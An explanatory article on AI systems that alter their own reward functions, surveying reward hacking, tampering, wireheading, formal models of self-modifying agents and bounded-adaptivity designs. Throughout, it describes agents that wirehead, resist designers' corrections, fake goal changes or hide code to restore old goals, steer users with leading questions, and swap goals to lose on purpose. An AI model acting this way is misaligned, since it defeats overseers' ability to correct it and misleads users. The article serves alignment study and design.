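# Letting AI systems modify their own reward functions: the risks, and designs that limit what may change

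## What it means for an AI system to change its own reward

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by trial and error. The system acts, a rule called the reward function scores what it did, and the training procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Usually people write the reward function, or train a second model on human judgements to supply it, and the system in training cannot alter it. Some systems now can, because they grade their own answers, write the code that computes their reward, or affect the human judgements behind it. Whether anyone should allow this depends largely on what evaluates the change and whether the system can influence that evaluation.

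AI systems already do much of the work of building their successors. In August 2026, Anthropic's model Claude led 26% of the company's model research and development, up from none in February, and collaborated on about 90% of it, according to Huamani's *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (2026). Humans supervised the work throughout. OpenAI has an automated "research intern" that does well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days, according to ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026).

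### A research assistant and its score

Suppose a company trains a research assistant, a language model that searches the web and writes a report in answer to a user's question. The policy is the trained network that decides at each step what to search for, read or write. The intended objective is what the company wants, something like accurate reports that cover what matters and that a reader can check. Nobody knows how to write that as a formula, so the company writes a list of criteria and has a second language model, the judge, mark each report against them.

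Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, trained a real assistant this way. For a question $x$ and a report $y$, the score is

$$S(x,y) = \frac{\sum_k w_k \, J(r_k, y)}{\sum_{k:\, w_k > 0} w_k}$$

where $r_k$ is a criterion, $w_k$ is its weight, and $J$ is the judge's verdict: 0, 0.5 or 1. A negative weight marks something the report should not do.

Say the list has four entries: the report answers the question (weight 3), its citations support its claims (2), it covers the main disagreement among experts (1), and it copies long passages word for word (−2). A report that answers the question, has citations that support only some of its claims, leaves out the disagreement and copies nothing earns 3 + 1 + 0 points out of a possible 6, for a score of 0.67. If it also copies, its score drops to 0.33. Other projects score reports somewhat differently. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), the judge marks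 each criterion from 0 to 4, and separate rewards cover formatting, citation quality and the use of search tools.

Instead of using the list, the company could show people pairs of reports, ask which is better, and train a network to predict their answers. This network is called a reward model. It predicts how good an output is, and its prediction is used as the reward in training.

Either way, the score captures only part of the intended objective. If the judge accepts any link as a citation, a policy can raise its score by scattering irrelevant links while the reports get worse, which is called reward hacking. If the policy instead alters the file that holds the criteria, or the judge's output, it is influencing the process that produces the reward, which is called reward tampering. The extreme case is wireheading, where the system takes control of its own reward signal and the score is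 high whatever the report contains.

### The reward is not the goal

Training the research assistant with a score does not necessarily make a high score its goal, so editing the score is not the same as editing its goals. The usual source for this point is *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), an essay by the alignment researcher Alex Turner. His argument concerns policy-gradient training, a family of methods that includes the ones Shao and colleagues and many other language-model developers use. The policy produces some behaviour, the reward function scores it, and an update makes the better-scoring choices more likely in similar situations. These updates change the network, but nothing in the procedure requires it to represent the score or have a high score as a goal.

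Turner's example is a person who presses a button whenever a robot puts trash in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever in the robot led it to do so, such as recognising trash and carrying it. If the robot later works out that the button drives its training, it still has no particular reason to seize the button, because no past update strengthened a tendency to pursue button presses. Turner reserves the term "reward optimizer" for an agent that reliably chooses getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward, and argues that selecting systems for high reward does not by itself produce such an agent. Similarly, evolution selected for reproductive success but did not produce people who care about it above all else.

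The argument is narrower than the essay's title suggests. Turner grants that training will strengthen thoughts about reward in an agent that already acts on them, and says the essay did not analyse the effect of pretraining a language model first. This is a large gap for present systems, because language models have typically been trained on a lot of text about reward functions before reinforcement learning begins, and so may well have reward-directed thoughts for it to strengthen. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether a given system pursues its reward.

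What does survive is the difference between two acts. Suppose the research assistant deletes the citation criterion from its list tonight. Its network is unchanged, so it will cite sources tomorrow exactly as it did today. Only further training on the shorter list would wear the habit away, and if the company has stopped training, the deletion does nothing at all. Now suppose the assistant rewrites the standing instructions that it reads before each task and takes out "cite every claim". Its behaviour changes at once, and the reward function stays as it was. (Some systems blur this by using the score at run time, drafting several reports and sending the one with the highest mark. There an edit to the reward takes effect immediately.)

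Theoretical work on self-modification mostly concerns agents that use a utility function to rank possible futures when they choose. Editing that function changes the agent's goal directly, whereas editing a reward function can change a system's goals later, through training on the new reward. A system that understands this has a reason to care what the reward function rewards, if only because, as Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) note in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, an end goal is more likely to be met if future versions of the agent share it.

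### Five routes to a changed reward

The routes differ in what the system touches and in how easily a person would notice.

- The system can edit the code or the goal directly. The research assistant has access to the machine that stores its criteria and deletes a line. Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, in *Surveying Safety-relevant AI Characteristics*, list two separate properties that matter here: whether the system's possible actions reach its own code or the machinery that generates its reward, and whether it has a disposition to modify itself in pursuit of an overall goal. They warn that the disposition sets the system against an operator who is trying to prevent such changes.
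- It can grade its own outputs. The company drops the separate judge and has the assistant mark its own reports. Each training update then changes the writer and the marker together, so the reward function drifts even though nobody edits a line of it.
- It can write new reward code. The company asks a model to draft the criteria, or a scoring program, and trains on the result. The new rule is at least a text that a person can read.
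- It can influence the people or the data from which the reward comes. If the company trains its reward model on users' ratings, and users rate confident reports more highly, a run of confident reports teaches the reward model to favour confidence. The system need not touch a file or intend anything.
- It can rewrite the written principles it is trained on. Some developers set out principles in plain language and have a model grade outputs against them. A system that revises the document changes every grade that depends on it, and a small change of wording may move many grades at once.

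In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) sorted 1,250 papers by what the system improves and who validates the improvement. In nearly all of them, an automatic signal drives the improvement while people audit the outcomes. Systems that rewrite their own definition of "better" without human review were rare. Chen and colleagues note that they can see leading companies' practices only to the extent that those companies publish them. This limits the survey because the most advanced work of this kind probably happens at those companies.

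### Why developers allow it

The plainest reason to let a reward function change is that one fixed in advance is likely to be wrong. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, illustrates this with King Midas, whose wish that everything he touched turn to gold was granted literally. Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call the reward function in use the proxy and the one that captures what people want the true reward. The proxy is unhackable if raising its expected total can never lower the expected total of the true reward. They show that leaving terms out of the true reward, or ignoring fine distinctions between roughly equivalent outcomes, usually fails to produce an unhackable proxy. Anyone who fixes a reward function in advance should therefore expect to need to revise it, but the same result applies to the revised version, whoever writes it.

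A reward that starts out adequate can also become inadequate as the policy's behaviour changes. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) argues that most training on criteria lists has this problem, because developers build the list, or the model that generates it, separately from the policy and then freeze it. The paper proposes training the criteria-writing model alongside the policy.

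The research assistant is an example of how a stale reward stops training from working. A common method samples a group of reports on the same question and compares each report's score with the rest of the group. Early on, some reports cite well and others badly, so the citation criterion separates them. A few thousand steps later, every report cites well. The criterion now adds the same amount to every score, which the comparison cancels out, so the policy learns nothing from it. The reports may still differ in ways that no criterion covers.

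Shao and colleagues designed their training around this problem. At each step, a separate model reads the sampled reports and what the assistant found in its searches, then proposes new criteria. Some reward strengths that the list does not yet cover, while others penalise bad habits, such as copying retrieved text verbatim to raise the citation score. The procedure then drops every changeable criterion on which all the reports score the same, ranks the rest by how much the scores vary, and keeps a limited number of the highest-ranked. Another set of criteria, which a model writes from search results before training begins, applies throughout training. Reinforcement learning raised the assistant's results on four benchmarks by between 6.4 and 16.0 points. The comparison is with the same model before reinforcement learning, so it does not show how much the changing criteria contributed.

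The assistant influences its own criteria here because the other model writes them using the assistant's reports. If every sampled report shares a fault, they all get the same mark on the criterion that penalises it, and the filter discards that criterion. This doesn't affect training at that step, because the criterion doesn't distinguish between the reports. But the criterion is then missing from the list until the criteria-writing model proposes it again.

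David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading reinforcement learning researchers, have proposed going further, with rewards that keep adapting to feedback from users.

### Why others refuse

Deleting the citation criterion raises the score of the report that earned 0.67 to 3 / 4, or 0.75. Anyone who tracks the score will see a gain, although the report is no better. Further training on the shorter list of criteria may produce reports with worse citations and higher scores.

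An ordinary training mistake leaves the standard for judging results unchanged, so results fall and somebody investigates. A mistake in the standard itself can remove the evidence that something is wrong. Chen and colleagues call a version of this "frame lock-in". Most of the self-improvement failures they describe leave traces in quantities the system already tracks, such as a narrowing range of outputs, but frame lock-in does not. A self-improvement loop can be stable, honest and well grounded while optimising an objective that is no longer worth pursuing, and detecting this requires criteria from outside the loop. This is more worrying when each system helps train the next. In an essay that The Decoder reported on in 2026, Anthropic warned that misalignment that is occasional at first might build up as systems improve themselves, becoming more common and harder to explain, until people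 could no longer control the systems.

This is a strong argument against letting a system change everything people use to judge it, but a much weaker one against letting it change only some of those things. A person who kept a copy of the old list could score the new reports against it and find the missing citations in minutes.

### Bounded adaptivity

Bounded adaptivity is a design in which a system may change some of its evaluation criteria within limits it cannot change. The criteria it may change are called the adaptive part, and the goals it may not change are called the core objective. For example, the research assistant might be allowed to add, drop and reweight criteria about coverage and style, but not to change the citation criterion or the program that enforces the limits.

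The meaning of "bounded" has shifted. Chen and colleagues use "bounded self-refinement" for systems that improve against a fixed external evaluator, and contrast it with open-ended self-improvement, which also changes the criteria and has no fixed external reference. Bounded adaptivity falls between the two. Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues used the word earlier, in *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (2013). They built a system that starts from a small seed of code and rewrites itself as it gains experience, and a prototype learned to hold spoken dialogue with people by watching them do it. The system is bounded in three ways. Its mission sets requirements and constraints, its architecture keeps some parts from ever being rewritten, and its computing resources and knowledge are finite. Their example of a part that must stay off limits is "the management of motivations", because a system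 that could rewrite it might escape its designers' constraints.

Steunebrink (2017), in a talk also titled *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement*, kept the bounds on task and resources and added one on ethics, but said that the bounds may be unknown beforehand and may change over time, which loosens them considerably. Steunebrink distrusts the alternative of proving in advance that a self-modifying system will stay safe. According to a profile by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, this is because designers cannot describe the world fully enough for such a proof to deserve much confidence.

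Steunebrink proposes instead that self-modifications be fine-grained, additive, tentative, rated over time and reversible. The research assistant, for example, would add one criterion at a time on trial, keep the existing ones, and remove the new one if experience showed that it worked badly. This scheme needs no proof, but the modification must not be able to affect its own rating, because otherwise any modification will pass its trial. In the longer term, Steunebrink proposes teaching the system ethical values that become stable before it can stop anyone from switching it off.

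The 2013 rule is stricter, but it assumes that a system's motivations are in a separate part that designers can protect from changes. This is true of Steunebrink's architecture, which represents goals separately from knowledge. Developers of a trained neural network can lock the file that holds its reward function, but they cannot isolate the goals that training produced, because those goals are spread through the same weights that every update changes.

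## How an agent judges a change to its own goals

If a system can rewrite its own goals, the first check on a change is whether the system would choose to make it. That depends on whether it judges the change by its current goals or by the goals it would have afterwards. Theorists have found exact conditions under which an idealised agent's ability to replace its utility function at will does no harm, and we can ask how many of those conditions a real system could meet.

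### Why an agent would protect its goals

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argues that almost all self-improving systems will protect their utility functions from modification. It reasons that an agent judges a replacement utility function as it judges any other action, by its present one. The main result of the replacement would be a future agent that pursues something else, which is usually worse by the present function. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) gives the example of a robot whose utility function rewards winning games of chess. The robot resists attempts to make it play checkers too, because it would then play less chess.

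An agent may sometimes have reason to change its own utility function, as Omohundro explained in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). These cases arise because a utility function has to be stored in physical memory, which takes up space and which others may be able to read. An agent might have an unusual utility function that refers to its own stored form. To save memory, it might delete parts that it never expects to use. Or it might add a desire for revenge and show it to a rival as a deterrent, a case that Omohundro credits to Carl Shulman. A system that would otherwise be destroyed may also accept a new goal that preserves some of the old one.

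Omohundro doubted that developers could lock such systems out of their own code. A capable system that expects to gain by modifying itself will try to get around the lock, for instance by building a second system to do what it cannot do itself. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) therefore looked for agents that could make any change to themselves but would not want to make a harmful one. They found that Omohundro's argument holds for some agents but not for others.

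### A model of an agent that can replace its goal

In the model, time passes in steps, and at each step $t$ the agent picks an action with two parts:

$$a_t = (\check{a}_t,\; u_{t+1})$$

Here $\check{a}_t$ is what the agent does in the world, such as a chess move, and $u_{t+1}$ is the utility function it will have at the next step. Choosing $u_{t+1} = u_t$ leaves the goal unchanged. The environment then returns a percept, which is whatever the agent observes. A utility function gives every history of actions and percepts a number from 0 to 1. To value a future, the agent adds up these numbers over all later steps, multiplying each one by a discount factor $\gamma < 1$ once for every step of delay. Later versions of the agent do whatever looks best under the utility function they have at that time.

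The agent can adopt any utility function at any step. This deliberately exaggerates what a real system could do, because an agent that leaves its goal alone when it has complete freedom will also do so when it has less. Ordinary learning doesn't count as self-modification here. A standard learning algorithm's behaviour changes as its history grows, but it always uses the same rule to choose the next action from the whole history.

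Everitt and colleagues compare three ways for the agent to value an action. Write $h_k$ for the history up to step $k$, leaving out the record of modifications. The values are

$$Q^{\text{hedonistic}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{same}}\Big[\sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{k-t}\, u_{k+1}(h_k)\Big]$$

$$Q^{\text{ignorant}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{same}}\Big[\sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{k-t}\, u_t(h_k)\Big]$$

$$Q^{\text{realistic}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{actual}}\Big[\sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{k-t}\, u_t(h_k)\Big]$$

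$\mathbb{E}_{\text{same}}$ is the expected total if the agent's current policy picks every future action. $\mathbb{E}_{\text{actual}}$ is the expected total if each action comes from the policy the agent will have at that time. The hedonistic agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have at that step. The ignorant agent uses its current utility function but assumes it will keep following its current policy even if it modifies itself. The realistic agent also uses its current utility function, but correctly predicts how its modified self will act.

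### The chess player that can type a new goal

Everitt and colleagues describe a generally intelligent agent that plays chess through a text interface. Its utility at each step is the reward it receives, which depends on making legal moves and winning. The agent finds a bug in the interface that lets it type a certain command in place of a move and replace its utility function with one that always returns 1.

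Suppose the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9 and ordinary play earns an average reward of 0.6 a step. A steady reward of $c$ a step is worth $c/(1-\gamma)$, so playing on is worth 0.6/0.1 = 6. After the switch every move is equally good, so the agent plays carelessly and earns, say, 0.1 a step by the original measure. The three agents value their options as follows, counting from the first move after the decision.

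| Agent | Scores the future with | Expects to act on | Keep the goal | Switch to "always 1" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hedonistic | the later utility function | its present policy | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | its current utility function | its present policy | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | its current utility function | its changed policy | 6 | 1 |

By the original measure the switch leads to a future worth 1, whichever agent makes it. Only the realistic agent sees this.

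The theorems show that the pattern is general. Theorem 14 covers the hedonistic agent. Let $V^{\pi}(h)$ be the value of following policy $\pi$ after history $h$, and let $\pi'$ be a policy that always adopts the utility function "always 1". Then for every policy $\pi$ and every history $h$,

$$V^{\text{hedonistic},\,\pi}(h) \le V^{\text{hedonistic},\,\pi'}(h).$$

Every utility function returns at most 1, so a future can be worth at most $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = 1/(1-\gamma)$. The policy $\pi'$ gets this maximum whatever it does in the world, so its chess can be arbitrarily bad. Predicting the changed policy correctly doesn't help, because the agent would still score the result with the new function.

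What the agent does next is less certain. It may care only about surviving to keep receiving its perfect score, and so try to stop anyone from changing the function back, or it may not mind being switched off. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) studied a related case in which the environment can read and rewrite the agent's code, and their reinforcement-learning agent ended up acting only to survive. Everitt and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning builds hedonistic agents. Their warning holds for agents that choose actions by expected reward, but Turner's argument shows that reinforcement learning is not guaranteed to produce such agents.

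Theorem 15 covers the ignorant agent. Take two policies, $\pi$ and $\tilde\pi$, that are identical except that after history $h$ they make different modifications. Then

$$V^{\text{ignorant},\,\tilde\pi}(h) = V^{\text{ignorant},\,\pi}(h).$$

The agent predicts the same actions and percepts whether or not it modifies itself, and scores them with the same function, so all modifications get the same score, even disastrous ones. It therefore has no incentive to change its goal, but also none to avoid changing it by accident. A Mars rover that damages its own computer by driving into a rock has modified its policy in this sense.

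Theorem 16 is the reassuring one. If the agent's initial policy $\pi_1$ is the best possible by the realistic value, then at every later step $t$, and for every history $h$ that the agent actually reaches,

$$Q^{\text{realistic}}_1(h, \pi_t(h)) = Q^{\text{realistic}}_1(h, \pi_1(h)).$$

The subscript 1 on $Q$ means that value is measured with the original utility function. In words, whatever policy the agent has given itself by step $t$ serves the original goal as well as the initial policy would have in the same situation. The proof is by induction. Suppose the policy at step $t$ is still optimal for the original goal. If it chose a successor that would act worse after some percept, that choice would have a lower expected value than choosing $\pi_1$, because the agent gives every percept a probability above zero. An optimal policy would not make that choice, so the policy at step $t+1$ is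 also optimal, and the same reasoning applies to every later step.

Everitt and colleagues concede that a realistic agent's good performance is "nearly tautological", since they measure performance by the quantity that the agent maximises. The main contribution of Theorem 16 is that it covers every optimal policy. The AI researcher Bill Hibbard had already proved that at least one optimal policy never modifies itself, but that is also true of the ignorant agent, which can still pick a bad modification because it looks just as good as the alternatives. A realistic agent may still change itself, for example to run faster, but only in ways that don't make it worse at achieving its original goal. Its designers don't need to add a penalty for self-modification to the utility function, which would be hard to do without also blocking useful changes.

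In current-utility evaluation, an agent scores a proposed change to its goals by the goals it has now. To preserve its goals, the agent needs both this evaluation and an accurate forecast of what the change will do.

### Does rationality require it?

According to Omohundro, rational agents in general will tend to preserve their goals. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that rationality requires this. They don't dispute that keeping a goal usually makes success more likely, but they argue that an agent can abandon a goal without ever acting irrationally, because it never fails to pursue a goal that it has. It pursues the goal until the moment of change, and afterwards the goal is no longer its own.

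A critic of Southan and colleagues responded on the online forum LessWrong with a simplified version of one of their examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days, and she knows she will lose this goal before she finishes unless she presses a button on the first day. The critic argues that if she decides not to press it, she is irrational at that moment, because she still wants a blue wall and is giving up something she needs to get it.

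The critic seems to be right about any agent whose goal is for the wall to end up blue. Southan and colleagues reply that a failure doesn't count against an agent if it happens after the agent has dropped the goal. But an agent that scored its options this way would expect no failures after dropping a goal and perhaps some after keeping it. It would therefore have a reason to drop any difficult goal, and would behave much like the hedonistic agent. Southan and colleagues don't predict that AI systems will do this. They say only that rationality doesn't forbid it. For designers, the dispute is useful because it shows that the scoring rule, rather than intelligence alone, determines whether a system keeps its goals, since a very capable hedonistic agent would just find the bug sooner.

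### What the safe result assumes

Theorem 16 depends on several conditions, and most of them are strong.

- The initial utility function is correct. The theorem protects whatever goal the agent starts with, and Everitt and colleagues say that this is little consolation if the goal is bad.
- The agent optimises perfectly, so that it always takes the action with the highest expected value.
- It knows which of its actions will modify it, and how its modified self would behave.
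- It does not tamper with its inputs.
- What it observes does not depend on how it has modified itself. Among other things, this means that nobody else reacts to the change.

The condition on inputs matters because an agent can wirehead by changing the inputs to its utility function while leaving the function itself alone. The realistic chess player will not replace its utility function, but under the theorem it could still alter the chess program to report a win after every move. Its utility is the reward it receives, so this would give it high utility. Ring and Orseau modelled this kind of wireheading as a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent set its own inputs. They tried four kinds of agent, which sought reward, a goal, correct predictions or knowledge. The box undermined all but the knowledge-seeking agent, which makes sense because an agent has little to learn from observations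 it wrote itself.

Omohundro's remedy is to define the goal in terms of the world rather than a record of it. If the chess robot's utility is the number in a register that counts its wins, it can raise that number without playing, but doing so would gain it nothing if its utility were actual wins. This is good advice, but it is hard to apply to a system like the research assistant, whose score comes from another model's marks, because the company has no direct measure of a report's quality to use instead.

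The condition on known consequences is also hard to meet. An agent cannot work out exactly what it would do with more computing power, because it would need that power to do so. Hibbard (2015), in *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption*, proposes that the agent learn to predict this from experience. It records how much value its past actions brought, treats those records as further observations, and learns a single model of both the world and its own performance. Chess programs show that such a forecast can work. Their playing strength is roughly related to how many moves ahead they search, so one can estimate how strong an improved program will be before building it. Estimating the effect of a new goal would be harder, because an agent with a long record of playing with different amounts of computing power would probably have no record of pursuing a different goal.

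### Errors that grow and errors that don't

No real system optimises perfectly or knows everything, so it matters whether the safe result still roughly holds when the agent is slightly imperfect. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) adds four kinds of small error to the realistic agent. The agent may choose actions slightly worse than the best available, have a slightly wrong utility function, have slightly wrong beliefs about the world, or discount the future too steeply. The first error can grow exponentially through self-modification, while the other three do not grow.

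Take an agent whose choices, judged at the start, fall short of the best possible value by at most $\epsilon$. Tětek and colleagues show that by step $t$ the expected loss, measured from that step onwards, can be as large as

$$\min\left(\frac{\epsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}},\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

up to a small constant factor. The proof needs only the discount. A loss of $\delta$ that begins at step $t$ looks like a loss of $\gamma^{t-1}\delta$ from the start. The agent's tolerance at the start is $\epsilon$, so it may accept any $\delta$ up to $\epsilon/\gamma^{t-1}$, and that limit rises with every step until there is nothing left to lose.

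With a discount factor of 0.9, a future can be worth at most 10. Let the tolerance $\epsilon$ be 0.1, or 1% of that. Suppose a chain of policies, each of which acts for one step and then hands over to the next. The first 44 do the right thing, and all later ones do the wrong thing and get no reward. Measured from step 1, the failure reduces the value by $0.9^{44} \times 10$, or about 0.097, which is within the tolerance. But at step 45, the agent loses all the value it could still have gained. With a discount factor of 0.5, the same 1% tolerance allows total failure from step 8.

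An error in the utility function has a different effect because the agent still optimises perfectly, but for a slightly wrong goal. Theorem 16 applies to that wrong goal, so every successor pursues it exactly as well as the first version did, and the gap between the wrong goal and the right one stays the same. If the utility function is off by at most $\epsilon$ for any history, the loss is at most $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. The factor of 2 arises because the agent may overrate a bad option by $\epsilon$ and underrate a good one by the same amount. With a discount factor of 0.9 and an error of 0.01, the bound is 0.2 out of a possible 10.

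Wrong beliefs can cause a larger loss, even when the error does not grow. The upper bound on this loss is $\frac{2}{1-\gamma} - \frac{2}{1-\gamma(1-\epsilon)}$, which for the same figures is about 1.65 out of 10, and the true worst case is at least half of that.

The exponential result is a worst case rather than a forecast, and Tětek and colleagues say that not every such agent will do this badly. The comparison with agents that cannot modify themselves also depends on when the guarantee applies. For the self-modifying agent, they assume only that its choices are nearly optimal as judged at the start. A fixed policy with only that guarantee could have the same flaw, because a policy can depend on the history and so could play well for 44 moves and badly from the 45th. Self-modification adds a way for a system that was nearly optimal in every situation to become one that is not.

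The result also depends heavily on the discount factor. If people cared about the future as little as the agent does, a disaster at step 45 would be a loss of only 0.097 to them as well. The result is worrying when the discount is there only to make the calculation manageable and the people relying on the system care about step 45 as much as step 1, which is likely to be the usual situation.

The reassuring result about wrong utility functions is also limited, because it requires the error to be small for every possible history. The reward functions that people write tend to be roughly right in familiar cases and badly wrong in a few strange ones, and a strong optimiser will seek out the strange cases if they score well. The research assistant's judge might mark 99% of reports correctly and still give full marks to a page of irrelevant links. In that case $\epsilon$ is close to 1 and the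 bound guarantees nothing.

Tětek and colleagues also correct a detail of Theorem 16. They recover the theorem with a simpler proof by setting $\epsilon$ to zero, but find that it holds "almost surely", meaning that exceptions are possible in circumstances with probability zero. These exceptions disappear if the agent gives every percept a nonzero probability, as the original definitions require.

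### Changes that pay by the agent's present goals

Current-utility evaluation does not always lead an agent to keep its goals. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) expands Omohundro's exception about revenge into a long list of cases in which an agent serves its present goals better by changing them. (An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system with broad abilities like a person's.) Such a change usually makes sense only if the agent cares how others treat it and they can see at least part of what its goals are.

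Sometimes an agent can best serve its present goal by changing that goal, because the change itself is useful. Miller and colleagues imagine a villain with a gun and a brain scanner who will shoot unless the scanner shows a new goal. When only the agent's behaviour matters, the agent could adopt a more useful behaviour and keep its goal.

An agent can sometimes serve its current goals better by visibly changing them. Suppose an agent promises Alice a reward for cooperating. Once she has cooperated, the agent gains nothing by rewarding her, so it won't. Alice can predict this and refuse to cooperate. If the agent visibly changes its goals so that it hates breaking promises, Alice can trust it, and the agent ends up better off by its old goals. In a negotiation over how to split $100, where both sides get nothing if they disagree, an agent that has visibly made itself hate receiving less than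 $80 will probably get $80, unless the other agent has made the same change. The strangest case is an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible and knows it will meet enemies who want to hurt it. It gives itself a horror of green paperclips and lets them find out. The enemies then make green paperclips to torment it, which increases the number of paperclips, as the agent originally wanted.

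These cases are consistent with Theorem 16, which assumes that observations do not depend on modifications. That assumption fails here, because Alice acts differently in response to the agent's change. The agents still use current-utility evaluation. They correctly forecast the results of each change, score it by their present goals, and decide to make it.

A series of such changes can still destroy the goal the agent started with. Miller and colleagues describe an alliance between an agent that wants paperclips and another that wants thumbtacks. To make the alliance binding, each changes its goal to value paperclips and thumbtacks equally, and each expects to gain by its original goal. A powerful third agent that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips then threatens war unless they adopt its goals. They agree, because the extra thumbtacks are worth more to them under their mixed goals than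 the lost paperclips. The agent that first wanted paperclips now works to rid the world of them, even though it made the right choice at each step by the goals it had at the time. Anyone who checks each new version of a system only against the previous one could miss the same kind of failure.

The agent could add a condition to its first change, forbidding any later change that makes things worse by its original goal, but this would undercut the reason for changing. The thumbtack maker has less cause to trust an ally whose commitment to thumbtacks gives way whenever paperclips are at stake. Faking the change would serve the agent even better, because it would win the trust without giving anything up. Miller and colleagues expect other agents to know this and to demand evidence that is hard to fake. They suggest that an agent might try to get around even that by hiding a program that restores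 its old goals later. Developers who question a system about its goals, and will shut it down if they dislike the answers, are in much the same position as those other agents.

### The same calculation applied to a correction

Suppose the chess player's designers discover a mistake in its utility function. They wanted it to win, but the function also rewards long games, so the agent drags them out. They propose to correct it. If the agent keeps its current function, it expects 0.6 a step, which is worth 6. After the correction, it would win quickly and earn, say, 0.4 a step by the old function, which is worth 4. It therefore prefers to keep the old function, and would give up anything worth less than 2 to prevent the change. The agent turned down "always 1" by the same calculation, which gives it no way to distinguish a corruption of its goal from a repair.

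Everitt and colleagues list this as a failure of corrigibility, which means accepting correction and shutdown without resisting or manipulating the people responsible. An ignorant agent would have no reason to resist, because it expects to go on acting as before whatever anyone does to its goals. For the same reason, nothing stops it from wrecking itself.

An agent may also remove features that its designers built in to help it improve. Exploration, which means trying actions that look worse in case they turn out to be better, usually lowers expected utility, so a realistic agent may modify itself to stop exploring. If the designers intend the utility function to change as the agent learns what people want, the agent may modify itself to stop learning, because the later functions are mistakes by the standard of its present one.

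Hibbard faced this problem when he tried to define an agent that serves human values. If the agent judges each plan by people's values at one fixed date, but its program moves that date forward as time passes, its choices conflict with its program, and it may delete the instruction that moves the date. If it judges plans by people's values as they change, it has no reason to delete that instruction, but it can raise its score by making people easier to please. Hibbard lets the values change, but scores an action zero if people would rate the same events more highly after it than before it. The agent has to learn from past cases which actions would have that effect, so Hibbard finds it hard to imagine a proof that the rule will work, though he thinks it may be possible to estimate the probability that it will.

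## Incentives to steer or block updates that come from people

Hibbard's concern about agents that make people easier to please applies to any system that learns its reward from people while trying to earn it. Such a system can raise its score by better satisfying people's preferences or by influencing what it learns about those preferences. Like the realistic agent, it may also have a reason to stop learning. A design that removes either the incentive to influence learning or the incentive to stop it can leave the other in place, or even create it.

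### Steering the answer

Suppose the research assistant doesn't know whether a user wants a quick summary or a fully checked report, and considers both equally likely. Summaries are easier to produce, so the assistant can earn a reward of up to 10 if the user wants a summary, but at most 2 if the user wants a checked report, which is hard. It will ask the user, and the answer will determine which reward function applies.

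A neutral question gives an expected reward of ½ × 10 + ½ × 2 = 6. A leading question, such as "A quick summary will do, won't it?", always gets a yes and gives 10. The assistant would therefore ask the leading question even if doing so reduced its reward by up to 4. This leaves its users worse off. If a summary is worth nothing to someone who wanted a checked report, users get ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5 on average.

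Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, work out when a learning process allows this. A learning process, in their sense, takes the complete history $h$ of the agent's actions and observations and gives each reward function $R$ a probability $P(R \mid h)$. The agent then values a policy $\pi$ at

$$V(\pi) = \sum_h P(h \mid \pi) \sum_R P(R \mid h)\, R(h)$$

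Like the hedonistic agent, it scores each history with the reward function that the same history taught it.

A process is unriggable if the agent's policy has no effect on the reward function it expects to learn. In symbols, the average

$$\sum_h P(h \mid \pi) \sum_R P(R \mid h)\, R$$

is the same for every $\pi$, and this remains true from any point in the history onwards. The research assistant's process fails the test, because the neutral question leads to an even mixture of the two reward functions and the leading question leads to the easy one every time.

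A process is uninfluenceable if what the agent learns depends only on facts about the world that it can discover but not change. Each possible environment $\mu$ fixes how likely each reward function is, and the history affects only the agent's beliefs about which environment it is in:

$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h)$$

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the difference with a child who will become a banker or a doctor, depending on what the first parent it asks recommends. If the child knows that its parents agree, but not on which career, the process is uninfluenceable because either parent's answer reveals the same fact. If each parent is equally likely to recommend either career, independently of the other, the process is unriggable because the child can't make either career more likely by choosing whom to ask. The child can still influence the process, since its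 choice of parent decides its career if the parents disagree. If the child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor", the process is riggable. The learning rule is the same in all three cases and only the child's knowledge differs, so a system that gets better at predicting people may become able to rig a process that it could not rig before.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse. For any unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one, defined over a larger set of possible environments, that gives the same expected reward function after every history. The two processes therefore lead to the same best behaviour.

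A learning process can be unriggable or uninfluenceable and still fail to teach an agent the goal its designers intended. Suppose a coin flip decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and its designers want it to win with whichever side it gets. Before the flip, the agent can swap the two goals, so that it is rewarded when its opponent wins. The process is unriggable because the agent has an even chance of ending up with the goal "white wins" whether or not it makes the swap. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent makes the swap. By the theorem, it would do exactly the same under some uninfluenceable process.

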